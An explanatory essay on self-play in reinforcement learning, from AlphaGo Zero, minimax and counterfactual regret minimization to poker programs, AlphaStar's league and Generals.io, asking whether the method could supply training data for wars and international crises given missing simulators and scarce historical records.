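# Can self-play supply training data for open-ended strategic conflict?

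## What self-play is and what it needs

In self-play, an AI system trains with or against copies of itself, earlier versions of itself, or variants that its developers train for the purpose. The system generates its own experience, so computation replaces human examples, and programs that learned this way now beat the best humans at Go and poker. It is much less clear whether the method could teach an AI system to fight a war, win a political struggle or negotiate, where nobody has written down the rules and the opponents are people. The answer bears on arguments that an AI system could teach itself to plan better than humanity.

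Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying things and receiving rewards. The system learns a policy, which is the rule, usually a neural network, that a player uses to pick its next move from what it has observed. The payoff is the number a player receives for an outcome, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it serves as the reward in training. A game is zero-sum if one side's gain is always the other side's loss. It is general-sum if the players' interests partly overlap, so that all can gain or all can lose. Go is zero-sum, but wars mostly are not, since both sides usually lose things that a settlement would have saved.

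### The loop in AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind published in 2017, is the standard example. It plays Go, a game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to enclose more territory than the other. Earlier versions of AlphaGo started from records of expert human games, but AlphaGo Zero started from random moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains how it reached superhuman play.

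The policy is a single neural network. Given a board position and the moves that led to it, the network outputs a probability for each possible next move and one further number, an estimate of whether the player to move will win. Training repeats a cycle:

1. The current best network plays a game against itself. Before each move a search procedure tries out 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. It looks further along moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far, and the program then chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one.
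2. The game goes on until both sides pass, one side resigns or the game reaches 722 moves. The scoring rule then gives +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser.
3. For every position in the game, the program stores the position, the search's distribution over moves and the eventual winner.
4. An update changes the network's weights so that its move probabilities come closer to those of the search and its estimate of the winner comes closer to the actual result.
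5. After every 1,000 training steps the new network plays 400 games against the current best one. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over as the player that generates the next batch of games.

The update reduces (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖². The first term is the squared error in the network's estimate v of the actual result z. The second term shrinks as the network's move probabilities p approach the search's probabilities π. The last term keeps the weights θ small, to keep the network from memorising its games.

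The cycle makes progress because the network plays better with search than without it. The network learns to imitate this stronger play, which improves the next search. The final score of each game keeps the process tied to who won, and no human judgement enters the cycle.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months before defeating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network on 29 million games over about 40 days. This network won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

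Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on human expert games for comparison. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player beat it within its first day of training. The order in which AlphaGo Zero learned was also unusual by human standards. It rediscovered well-known corner sequences and later preferred variants that professionals had not known, but it was late to understand "ladders", a capturing pattern that human players learn early.

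In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program at IBM that improved by playing against itself. It introduced the technique now known as temporal-difference learning, in which the estimate for a later position corrects the estimate for an earlier one. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon applied that technique to backgammon with a neural network in the early 1990s and came close to the best human players. Silver and colleagues point out that the self-play programs of those decades still relied on human help in the form of hand-designed descriptions of the position, hand-set values for the pieces, or existing programs as opponents. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a generic version of the AlphaGo Zero method that learned chess and shogi as well as Go. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researcher Eric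 Jang said that KataGo, an open-source program from 2020, cut the computation needed for a very strong self-taught Go player about 40-fold.

### What the loop relies on

AlphaGo Zero learned "without human knowledge" in the sense that it used no human games, but it did have perfect knowledge of the rules. Silver and colleagues list what that covered: which moves are legal in each position, what position follows from each move, when the game ends and who has won. They note that anyone applying the method to a different game would have to replace these items.

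Even Go's scoring rules had to be changed for self-play. Under the rules human players use, the result is not well defined if play stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory. Humans can resolve this between themselves, but a training loop cannot, so DeepMind used a variant, Tromp-Taylor scoring, that gives a definite result for any final position.

AlphaGo Zero depends heavily on its exact copy of the rules, which it uses to search ahead. Fully trained, it reached 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Its network alone, playing whichever move it rated highest, reached 3,055, slightly below the first AlphaGo of 2015. The difference comes from trying out moves on a simulator that is never wrong and that the program can reset to the current position 1,600 times in less than half a second.

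The general theory has the same requirements in more abstract form. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a game by its players, the possible states of the world, each player's possible actions, what each player can observe, the probability of every next state given everyone's actions, a reward for each player, a discount on later rewards, and a starting point. Someone who wanted to run self-play on a war would have to specify all of these. Five practical conditions follow.

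| The loop relies on | Go, as AlphaGo Zero played it | A war or an international crisis |
|---|---|---|
| A simulator that is fast, correct and can return to any position | The rules give the next position exactly | No rule gives the next state; a referee, a set of tables or a model has to estimate it |
| A known set of moves | At most 361 points on the board, or a pass | Parties invent moves, and new parties can join |
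| A payoff at the end | +1 or −1, by a fixed scoring rule | Each side values outcomes differently, may conceal how, and may change its mind |
| Opponents worth learning from | The best version of the program so far, always close to its own strength | People, whose limits and ways of reading a move are partly unknown |
| An end that comes soon | At most 722 moves, under five minutes at 0.4 seconds a move | No fixed end; some confrontations last for decades |

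Researchers have relaxed the conditions on information and opponents a good deal, but they have much less experience doing without a simulator. Silver and colleagues describe their approach as most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which every player sees everything, but self-play has since worked in poker, where the opponent's cards are hidden. Copies of oneself are provably good enough opponents in two-player zero-sum games. Elsewhere, developers have had to find better ones. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, trained against a league of specially built rivals, and Cicero, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy, learned partly from human games. In all of these cases, though, software still enforced the rules, listed the legal moves and worked out the result.

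Speed is probably the lesser problem in simulating a war, since a computer can run some model of one very quickly. Correctness is harder, because the effect of a move in a crisis depends on how the other side reads it, whereas a stone on a Go board captures the same stones whatever the opponent thinks of it. Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, suggest that the opening phase of a crisis may be the most volatile because the parties often do not yet know each other's red lines or how their own actions will come across. They also describe how restraint can show that a state will keep its promises but can also look like weakness, a dilemma with no counterpart in Go. To get this right, a simulator would need a correct model of the particular people in charge.

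### How much real data there is

If a simulator cannot be trusted, the obvious alternative is to learn from history. The best-known record of international crises comes from the International Crisis Behavior Project, which the political scientists Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld founded in 1975. According to its *Project Info* page, its researchers set out to study all military-security crises since the end of the First World War, so its count includes nearly all of them.

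*International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2007) defines a crisis at two levels. A single state is in a foreign policy crisis when its top decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a high probability of military hostilities. An international crisis is an unusual and more intense disruption between two or more adversaries that makes military hostilities (or, during a war, an adverse change in the military balance) highly probable and challenges the existing structure of the international system.

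*Version 16*, the current release of the International Crisis Behavior Project's data, contains 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021. These involved 1,131 participants, counting a state once for each crisis it took part in. Iakhnis and James (2019) collected 86 "near crises", which lack just the raised likelihood of military hostilities, but including them brings the total to only 598.

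AlphaGo Zero's shorter run produced 4.9 million games in about three days, or roughly 19 games a second. At that rate, it took a little under half a minute to play as many games as there are recorded crises. By the end, it had played nearly ten thousand games per recorded crisis. The 40-day run played more than fifty thousand per crisis.

The comparison is a bit unfair to the historical record, because a crisis holds far more information than a game of Go. But the record has a defect that more cases would not fix. Each crisis happened once, with one choice at each turn, and nobody can go back to see where a different choice would have led. AlphaGo Zero learned by comparing the results of different choices at every move. The crises on record are also a biased selection. As Beardsley and colleagues note, a challenger has usually considered the defender's visible strength before starting one,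 so the challenges that would have gone badly tend to be missing.

It is not always clear who the players in a conflict were. The International Crisis Behavior Project lists 109 crises from 1918 to 1994 as "one-sided", meaning that one state saw itself as being in a crisis and its adversary did not. It can also be unclear when a crisis ended. In the 2007 release, Brecher and Wilkenfeld left the Iranian and North Korean nuclear disputes pending and remarked that each probably contained several crises.

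### Rigid games and open-ended ones

Professional wargamers have worked with this difficulty for two centuries and have terms for it. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) divides wargames into two kinds. In a quantitative or "rigid" game, players choose from a fixed set of options and the rules determine the consequences. In a qualitative or "free play" game, players say in words what they would do, anything possible in real life counts as a valid move, and a moderator decides the outcome. In the 1950s, mathematicians and social scientists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed competing versions of a Cold War game, one of each kind.

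Self-play was developed entirely in closed games, which are contests whose rules for moving, ending and scoring are fixed in advance and can run on a computer. An open-ended strategic conflict is a contest between human-led parties in which the available moves, the stakes and even the list of players can change. Many contests mix the two. In Diplomacy, players may say anything to one another while they negotiate, but they must choose their armies' orders from a short list.

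In a free game the moderator, or adjudicator, does the job that the rules do in Go. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, traces the argument over how to do it back to Kriegsspiel, the Prussian war game of the 1820s, which resolved moves with tables and dice. By the 1870s many umpires had switched to their own judgement because the tables were too slow for real operations, but this introduced their own biases. The US Naval War College's handbook still lists both methods, "rigid" and "free", along with a "semi-rigid" one in which the umpire may overrule the tables. Epstein also cites the wargame specialist Stephen Downes-Martin, who calls the adjudicator "the dominant player" because whoever decides what moves achieve controls the reality that everyone else responds to.

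Until recently a free game needed human players and a human umpire, which ruled out playing it millions of times. Large language models have removed that obstacle. In Hogan and Brennen's system, Snow Globe, language models play the parts and another one adjudicates, so a program can now run an open-ended game from start to finish. But we lack a reason to believe the rulings. Epstein, who runs a wargaming consultancy, had AI judges rule twice on the same 378 player actions with the dice rolls held fixed. When a judge could only adjust a number from the rulebook, 3 to 6% of outcomes changed between the two runs, and when it ruled freely, 14 to 16% did. The study is a preprint that covers nine games with scripted players, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. It also measures only whether a judge rules consistently, and a consistent judge could still be wrong about what a blockade or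 an ultimatum would lead to.

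## Why self-play is enough in two-player zero-sum games

Self-play has a firm theoretical basis in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Every such game with a finite list of moves has a strategy that achieves the best result a player can guarantee against any opponent, and a program can find it by playing against itself. The program does not need records of human games because the strategy does not depend on how humans play.

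### A strategy that is safe against anyone

John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928. It covers games with two players, opposed payoffs and a finite number of strategies on each side, and it lets players choose between their strategies at random, with whatever probabilities they like. The theorem says that each such game has a value, v. One player has a strategy that earns at least v on average whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has a strategy that never concedes more than v on average. If A is the table of payoffs to the first player, and p and q are the probabilities with which the two players choose their strategies, then

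max over p of (min over q of pᵀAq) = min over q of (max over p of pᵀAq) = v.

The left side is the highest payoff the first player can guarantee, even if the opponent knows p and picks the most harmful reply. The right side is the lowest payoff the opponent can hold the first player to, even if the first player knows q. By the theorem, the two are equal.

In the following game, one player picks a row and the other picks a column. The number in the chosen cell is what the row player wins and the column player loses.

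| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 1 |

A row player who always picks the same row loses 1 each time to anyone who notices. Suppose they instead pick row 1 with probability 0.4 and row 2 with probability 0.6. Against column 1 this earns 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 on average, and against column 2 it earns −0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, so any mixture of the columns also gives 0.2. The row player can't guarantee more, because the opponent would pick column 2 if row 1 were more likely and column 1 if it were less likely. The column player can likewise pick column 1 with probability 0.4, which holds the row player to 0.2 whichever row they choose. So the value of the game is 0.2.

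The calculation used the four numbers in the table and no information about the opponent. The result holds against a beginner, a champion or someone who knows the probabilities in advance, because each of them can only choose between the same two columns. The strategy is therefore safe against any human, even though it was found without playing against people.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone, and the two 0.4 strategies form one. In *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out that two-player zero-sum games are special because two players can compute their equilibrium strategies separately and the resulting pair is still an equilibrium. They add that a player at equilibrium is sure not to lose on average only if the rules favour neither side or the players swap sides. In the small game, for example, the column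 player loses 0.2 per round even with perfect play.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this. It is how much an opponent can win with the best possible reply, beyond the value of the game. The 0.4 strategy has an exploitability of zero. Always picking row 1 has an exploitability of 1.2, because the best reply turns an average gain of 0.2 into a loss of 1.

### Fictitious play

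Algebra is enough to solve a game whose table has four numbers, but larger games need a learning procedure. George Brown, a mathematician who worked at RAND, described one called fictitious play in 1951. Each player records the opponent's past moves and plays the best reply to an opponent who picks moves at random from that record.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Suppose two copies of a program start with rock, and each keeps its current move when two moves look equally good. The copies are identical, so they always make the same move and build up the same record.

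| Rounds | Move both copies play | Record so far (rock, paper, scissors) | Most an opponent could win per round against the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 2–4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | 0.50 |
| 5–10 | Scissors | 1, 3, 6 | 0.30 |
| 11–19 | Rock | 10, 3, 6 | 0.21 |
| 20–31 | Paper | 10, 15, 6 | 0.16 |
| 32–46 | Scissors | 10, 15, 21 | 0.13 |
| 47–64 | Rock | 28, 15, 21 | 0.11 |

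The latest move keeps cycling from rock to paper to scissors, and at any moment an opponent who knew it could win every round. But the proportions of the three moves in the whole record approach one third each, which is the equilibrium. When the copies have played a lot of rock, paper does better and better against the record until it overtakes rock, and the copies switch to paper. From the third run on, each run of the same move is three rounds longer than the one before, but the record grows much faster than the runs do, so each run shifts the proportions less. After 10,000 rounds, an opponent could win less than 0.01 per round on average from a player who drew moves at random from the record.

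Julia Robinson proved, also in 1951, that the average strategies in fictitious play approach a solution in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Her proof is about the average, so it doesn't apply to a program that keeps only its newest version. AlphaGo Zero kept a single best network, and researchers have since found ways to beat very strong Go programs that were trained similarly.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

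Fictitious play requires a best reply to the whole game in every round, which takes a lot of computation in a game the size of poker. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimization, which needs less. Nearly all strong poker programs since then have used some version of it.

Regret is a number that compares what a player earned with what the best single strategy would have earned, in hindsight, against the same opponent play. For player i after T rounds, the average regret is

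Rᵢ = (1/T) × max over s of Σₜ [uᵢ(s, opponent's strategy in round t) − uᵢ(strategies actually played in round t)],

where uᵢ is player i's expected payoff and s is any fixed strategy. In the table above, the two copies tied all 64 rounds and so earned nothing. Always playing paper would have won 28 rounds and lost 21, so the average regret is 7/64, or 0.11.

If both players' average regret is below ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching to something else. The argument is short:

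1. Suppose player 1 earned A per round on average. The game is zero-sum, so player 2 earned −A.
2. Player 1's regret is below ε, so no fixed strategy would have earned more than A + ε against what player 2 did. A fixed strategy earns as much against player 2's rounds, on average, as it would against player 2's average strategy. So nothing earns more than A + ε against that average strategy.
3. The same reasoning for player 2 shows that nothing player 2 could do would push player 1's average strategy below A − ε.
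4. If the two average strategies meet, player 1 therefore earns at least A − ε. Switching would earn at most A + ε, a gain of no more than 2ε. The same holds for player 2.

The argument depends on the zero-sum condition in step 1. If player 2's earnings were something other than −A, the bounds in steps 2 and 3 would refer to different quantities and couldn't be combined. The argument doesn't depend on how the players kept their regret low, so any learning method that drives regret towards zero against every possible opponent will reach an equilibrium when it plays itself.

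The remaining problem is how to keep regret low in a game with trillions of decision points. A poker player can't see the opponent's cards, so they have to play the same way in every situation that looks the same to them. Such a group of situations is called an information set. For every action in every information set, the method keeps a running total of how much more the player would have earned by always taking that action there. It weights each amount it adds by the probability that the cards and the opponent's play would have led to that point if the player had tried to reach it, which is why the regret is called "counterfactual". The player then chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. If calling has a total of 30, raising 10 and folding −5, the player calls three times in four, raises one time in four and never folds. If no total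 is positive, the player picks at random.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets, so the program can reduce regret at each set independently. They also proved an upper limit on average regret that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the limit takes four times as many rounds.

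They tested the method on a version of two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The full game has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, too many to store, so they grouped similar hands together and solved a simplified game with 1.65 × 10¹² states. After two billion rounds and nearly two weeks on four processors, the strategy had an exploitability of 2.2 thousandths of a bet per hand within the simplified game. By comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths of a bet per hand.

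The bookkeeping needs a simulator. After each simulated hand, the program reviews its decisions and calculates what every other action would have earned. Brown and Sandholm explain that it can do this because it knows the strategies of all the players in that round. The historical record of crises does not allow this comparison.

### The poker matches

The main test for these methods was heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Each player has two private cards, shares up to five public ones and can bet any amount up to a fixed stack of chips. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet at the start of the hand) per hand, written mbb. Professionals consider 50 mbb a sizeable margin. In 2015 Claudico, which played a precomputed solution to a simplified version of the game, lost to professionals by 91 mbb.

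| Program | Human opponents | Hands | Program's margin per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, late 2016 | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 486 mbb after adjusting for luck (95% interval ±40) |
| Libratus, January 2017 | 4 specialists in the two-player game, one at a time | 120,000 | 147 mbb (p = 0.0002) |
| Pluribus, 2019 | 5 professionals at a table with one copy, from a pool of 13 | 10,000 | 48 mbb (standard error 25) |
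| Pluribus, 2019 | 1 professional at a table with five copies, two people in turn | 10,000 | 32 mbb (standard error 15) |

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a poker program that stores no complete strategy. Each time it has to act, it uses counterfactual regret minimization to solve the next part of the hand, and a neural network estimates how valuable each possible holding would be after that. The researchers trained the network on about 11 million randomly generated poker situations solved by the program's own solver, and used no expert games.

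The organisers asked each professional to play 3,000 hands within four weeks. Eleven of the 33 played that many, one after the deadline. DeepStack beat 10 of those 11 by a statistically significant margin. The opposition could have been stronger, since the players did not specialise in the two-player game and only the best three received a prize.

Moravčík and colleagues also estimated exploitability, which head-to-head results don't measure. They used a test opponent that knew the program's probabilities and looked for profitable replies. The test gives only a lower limit, since a better opponent might win more. Three leading programs that relied on simplified games lost between 3,302 and 4,675 mbb per hand to it, over four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. The test opponent lost more than 350 mbb per hand to DeepStack. DeepStack's method provably comes arbitrarily close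 to an equilibrium, given enough computation and a good enough network. But to play at human speed the program considered only a few bet sizes, and Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that the proof therefore doesn't apply.

Libratus faced harder opponents than DeepStack did. In *Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) report a 20-day match against four specialists, who shared $200,000 according to how well they did. Libratus beat each of them. Its basic strategy came from playing simulated hands against itself, and it worked out a more detailed one during the later part of each hand. None of its techniques used human games. I think this match is better evidence than DeepStack's that self-play reached a superhuman level in two-player poker.

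Pluribus played six-player poker, where the theory no longer applies. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with a game in which several lemonade sellers each choose a spot on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. Every evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each seller computes an equilibrium separately and takes their spot in it, they will probably not end up evenly spaced. So with more than two players, playing one's part in an equilibrium no longer guarantees a good result. Regret still shrinks in self-play, but this only means that, against copies of itself, the program does about as well as any fixed strategy would have done.

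Pluribus won anyway. It computed its basic strategy in eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent, and searched for a better one during play. Each of its opponents had won more than a million dollars at poker. The evidence is weaker than for Libratus, because the margins are only about twice their standard errors, but Pluribus came out ahead in both formats. Poker is probably a favourable case, because its rules forbid collusion and so leave players few ways to gang up on one opponent, whereas much of war and politics consists of forming coalitions. Brown and Sandholm claim only that self-play with search produces superhuman strategies in some large multiplayer games, and don't say how to recognise those games in advance.

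### What the guarantee leaves out

Not losing on average is a modest goal. In the small game with rows and columns, if the column player always picks column 1, the 0.4 strategy still earns 0.2 per round, while always picking row 1 would earn 2. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player only ties on average with someone who nearly always plays rock. Equilibrium players do better in poker, because many mistakes there cost the opponent money even if nobody tries to exploit them. The large margins over professionals came from such mistakes.

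To take full advantage of a weak opponent, a program needs information about that opponent that self-play doesn't provide. Libratus and Pluribus essentially didn't try to exploit their opponents' weaknesses. Brown and Sandholm give two reasons. A player who departs from equilibrium to exploit someone usually becomes exploitable in turn, and existing techniques need far more hands than a human does to spot a weakness. A government in a crisis usually wants more than a guarantee of at least the value of the game. If its adversary is badly informed or divided, most of its potential gain may come from knowing that.

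The guarantee also applies only to average results, so a strategy with the best possible average can still lose any particular hand. Poker involves so much luck that, according to Moravčík and colleagues, even 80,000 hands may be too few to separate two players whose skill differs considerably. They needed a special statistical technique to get clear results from 3,000. A single loss matters little to someone who plays thousands of hands for small stakes, but it matters more to a state that may fight only one war of a given kind.

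The most demanding assumption is that the simulated game matches the real one. Suppose the true payoff for row 1 against column 2 in the small game is −3 instead of −1. The row player trains on the wrong table, learns to play row 1 with probability 0.4, and expects to earn at least 0.2 per round on average. But against an opponent who picks column 2, the row player's average payoff is 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 1 = −0.6. More self-play on the wrong table would not correct the error, because it would still lead to 0.4.

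Something similar happened in poker, even though its rules are known exactly. Zinkevich and colleagues warned that a strategy with low exploitability in a simplified game might still be exploitable outside it. Moravčík and colleagues later tested a program that treated every hand of cards separately. Its training was thorough, taking about 14 processor-years, but included only folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. The test opponent lost money to the program when limited to those four actions. When it could also bet amounts that were not in the training, it won 2,403 mbb per hand, three times what the program would have lost by folding every time.

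Libratus dealt with this by computing a new reply whenever an opponent made a bet it had no prepared answer to. In a test on a smaller poker game, Brown and Sandholm found that this cut exploitability by more than a factor of ten compared with treating the unfamiliar bet as the nearest familiar one. Each night during the match, Libratus also computed answers to the opening-round bets that its opponents had made most often and that were furthest from those it had studied. In effect, it used the human players' bets to find where its simplified game differed from the real one.

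These repairs were possible because the rules of poker determine exactly what a bet of any size does, including one the program has never seen. The program could add the missing bet to its version of the game and solve it again. In a war, an adjudicator would first have to decide what the unexpected move does.

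## Choosing opponents: cycles, leagues and blind spots

Many games are too large for the regret-tracking methods that worked in poker. Developers instead train a neural network by reinforcement learning and must choose its opponents. The simplest choice is the latest copy of itself, which is roughly how AlphaGo Zero learned. In other games, this can make a program cycle through strategies without improving overall. Even a program far above human level may have blind spots that a much weaker opponent can exploit.

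### Strategies that beat one another in cycles

Suppose a strategy game offers three plans. An early attack beats investing in the economy, because the investor has no army yet. A solid defence beats the early attack. Investing beats the solid defence, because the defender has spent resources on walls that nobody attacks. A program that trains only against its latest copy may learn to attack early, then to defend, then to invest, and then to attack early again, beating its previous version each time without getting better overall.

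The program can also lose skills it once had. If its current copy never attacks early, the program no longer loses games because of a weak defence, and each update to the network may make that defence a little worse. Fictitious play avoids both problems because average strategies converge, but it requires a good reply to the entire history of play.

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) examined how common such cycles are in games that people actually play. They proved that cycles can be enormous, using strategies that recognise one another by their opening moves:

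1. Give each strategy a number, and write any table you like of which strategy beats which.
2. Each strategy opens with moves that spell out its own number, and reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves.
3. Both look up the result in the table. The strategy that should lose then plays to lose, and the other plays to win.

This works as long as either player can still win after they exchange numbers. In Go, each player can encode about 1,000 binary digits in the order they fill their own half of the board, without any captures. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, in which each one beats the next and the last beats the first.

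Nobody would play these strategies, and a player who always tries to win could not follow them. Czarnecki and colleagues place them in the middle of the range of skill and suggest that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, with height representing overall strength and width the number of cycles among strategies of similar strength. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to almost everything, and wide at low to middling skill. It narrows again towards perfect play, as style matters less.

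To test this, they built about 1,000 artificial players for each of several small games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. The players searched ahead to different depths, and some tried to lose. The researchers played them all against one another, computed an equilibrium, removed the strategies it used, and repeated this with the remaining strategies. The size of each removed group measures the width of the spinning top at that height. All the small games showed the expected shape.

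It also appeared in StarCraft, but that data came from AlphaStar's training, and Czarnecki and colleagues warn that it may reflect AlphaStar more than StarCraft. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) also found that cycles relate to strength differently in the AlphaStar data than in games such as Hex. *JiangJun* (2023) provides better evidence from a full-sized game. It reports the same shape for human players of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with the most cycles at middling ratings.

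The shape matters for training. Czarnecki and colleagues simulated a learner that keeps a small population of strategies and repeatedly replaces the oldest. To make the test hard, the replacement was always the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but populations above a critical size, which depended on the game, nearly always reached the strongest strategies. A program that starts higher up needs a smaller population, because the shape is narrower there. The researchers suggest this is why imitating humans or searching ahead helps so much, since both start the program above the widest part.

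It is doubtful that war has this shape. The hypothesis concerns games that people like to play, and people tend to drop games in which practice doesn't help. Wars were not selected in this way. In the study, the game closest to a military decision was Blotto, in which each player divides ten units among five fields and wins the fields where they have more. Blotto did not have the shape, and its cycles grew with skill because strong players must be unpredictable about which fields they reinforce. However, Blotto is a single simultaneous choice, while wars unfold over time, and Czarnecki and colleagues think the sequence of moves gives most real games their shape.

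### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a video game in which players build an economy and an army in real time and see only what their own units can see. At each step a player has about 10²⁶ possible choices. AlphaStar dealt with cycles by training against a whole league of opponents, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Training went as follows:

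1. A network learned to predict the next action in recorded human games. This alone put it above 84% of ranked human players.
2. Reinforcement learning then improved the network. Throughout this stage it paid a penalty for departing from the human-like policy, and in some games it also earned a reward for following a strategy taken from a human game.
3. Three main agents, one for each of the game's three "races", played against themselves and against past members of the league. In the games against the league, matchmaking favoured opponents that tended to beat them. An opponent that won 60% of its games against an agent came up three times as often as one that won 20%.
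4. Three main exploiters played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
5. Six league exploiters played against all past members, to find weaknesses that the whole league shared.
6. From time to time each agent added a frozen copy of itself to the league. The exploiters could then start again from the human-imitating network, so that they would find something different.

An exploiter does not have to be a good player. Even if it relies on a trick that any prepared opponent could stop, the main agents still have to learn to stop it. In an interview for Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*, the professional player Dario Wünsch showed a match in which AlphaStar plugged a deliberate gap in a wall of buildings with a single unit. Vinyals credited this to ordinary reinforcement learning, but "especially" to the exploiters.

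Each of the 12 agents trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialised chips, and the league grew to almost 900 players. AlphaStar then played anonymously on the official online ladder, with limits on its speed. It reached Grandmaster, the ladder's top tier, with all three races and was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

Vinyals and colleagues also trained smaller versions to see what each part contributed. They trained these on one map and one pairing of races, for at most ten billion steps. On the rating scale below, a bot that never acts scores 0, and StarCraft's built-in "very easy" and "elite" bots score 418 and 603.

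| What they varied | Version | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | All past versions, equally often | 1,143 |
| | Past versions, favouring the difficult ones | 1,273 |
| | Latest copy only | 1,519 |
| | Half latest copy, half difficult past versions | 1,540 |
| League members | Main agents only | 1,540 |
| | Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 |
| | Main agents and both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 |
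| Human data | None | 149 |
| | Imitation without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| | Imitation as a starting point only | 1,020 |
| | Also a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| | Also rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

The version without human data did worse than the "very easy" bot. Vinyals and colleagues explain this with the example of a program that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it uses them badly and loses, so it learns not to build them. To discover that aircraft are good, it would have to stumble on a sequence of thousands of sensible actions. Starting from the human-imitating network avoided this failure, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 points to what imitation alone had reached. The penalties and rewards that held the program near human play added another 520 points. Vinyals and colleagues credit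 them with keeping strategies varied throughout training.

The exploiters added 284 points, which corresponds to winning about 84% of games against the version without them. Playing only the latest copy lowered the rating by just 21 points compared with the mixture. That figure understates the problem because the rating is an average, so a program can have a good rating and still have forgotten how to beat an old opponent. Vinyals and colleagues also measured each program's win rate against the past version that beat it most often. This win rate averaged 46% for the program that played only its latest copy, and about 70% for the three that played past versions.

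### An agent that needed no league

Generals.io is an online game in which each player starts with one "general" on a grid, spreads across the map and tries to capture the opponent's general, which is hidden at first. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained without human games or a population of opponents. The program learned only from wins and losses against the current version of itself, and reached first place on a ladder of more than 5,000 players.

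In an earlier attempt, *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (Straka and Schmid, 2025), a program trained first on human games and then with plain self-play settled into constant attack. It still climbed from about 150th to about 100th place, but experienced players who defended well could beat it. Adding a reward for being ahead in land, army and castles, and training against a pool of three opponents continually refilled with past versions, moved it into the top 25. The final version won 78% of its games against the version trained with plain self-play.

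Straka (2026), in *Superhuman Generals.io Agent from Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that these repairs made up for a shortage of experience. The earlier program had trained on about 143 million samples. For the new one, Straka and colleagues rewrote the simulator to run on graphics chips, where it plays tens of millions of turns a second, and trained the program for seven days on four chips. Straka reports 260 billion timesteps, while the settings in the paper imply about 40 billion game turns, so the two figures probably count different things. By either count, the new program had hundreds of times as much experience as the old one.

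The program did get some help with exploration. A network that plays at random almost never captures a general across a full map, so it would learn nothing from wins and losses. Straka and colleagues therefore started with the two generals a few steps apart and increased the distance as the program improved. Human games gave AlphaStar similar help. This method worked because the generals can simply be placed closer together, and it is harder to see an equivalent for learning to use aircraft in StarCraft.

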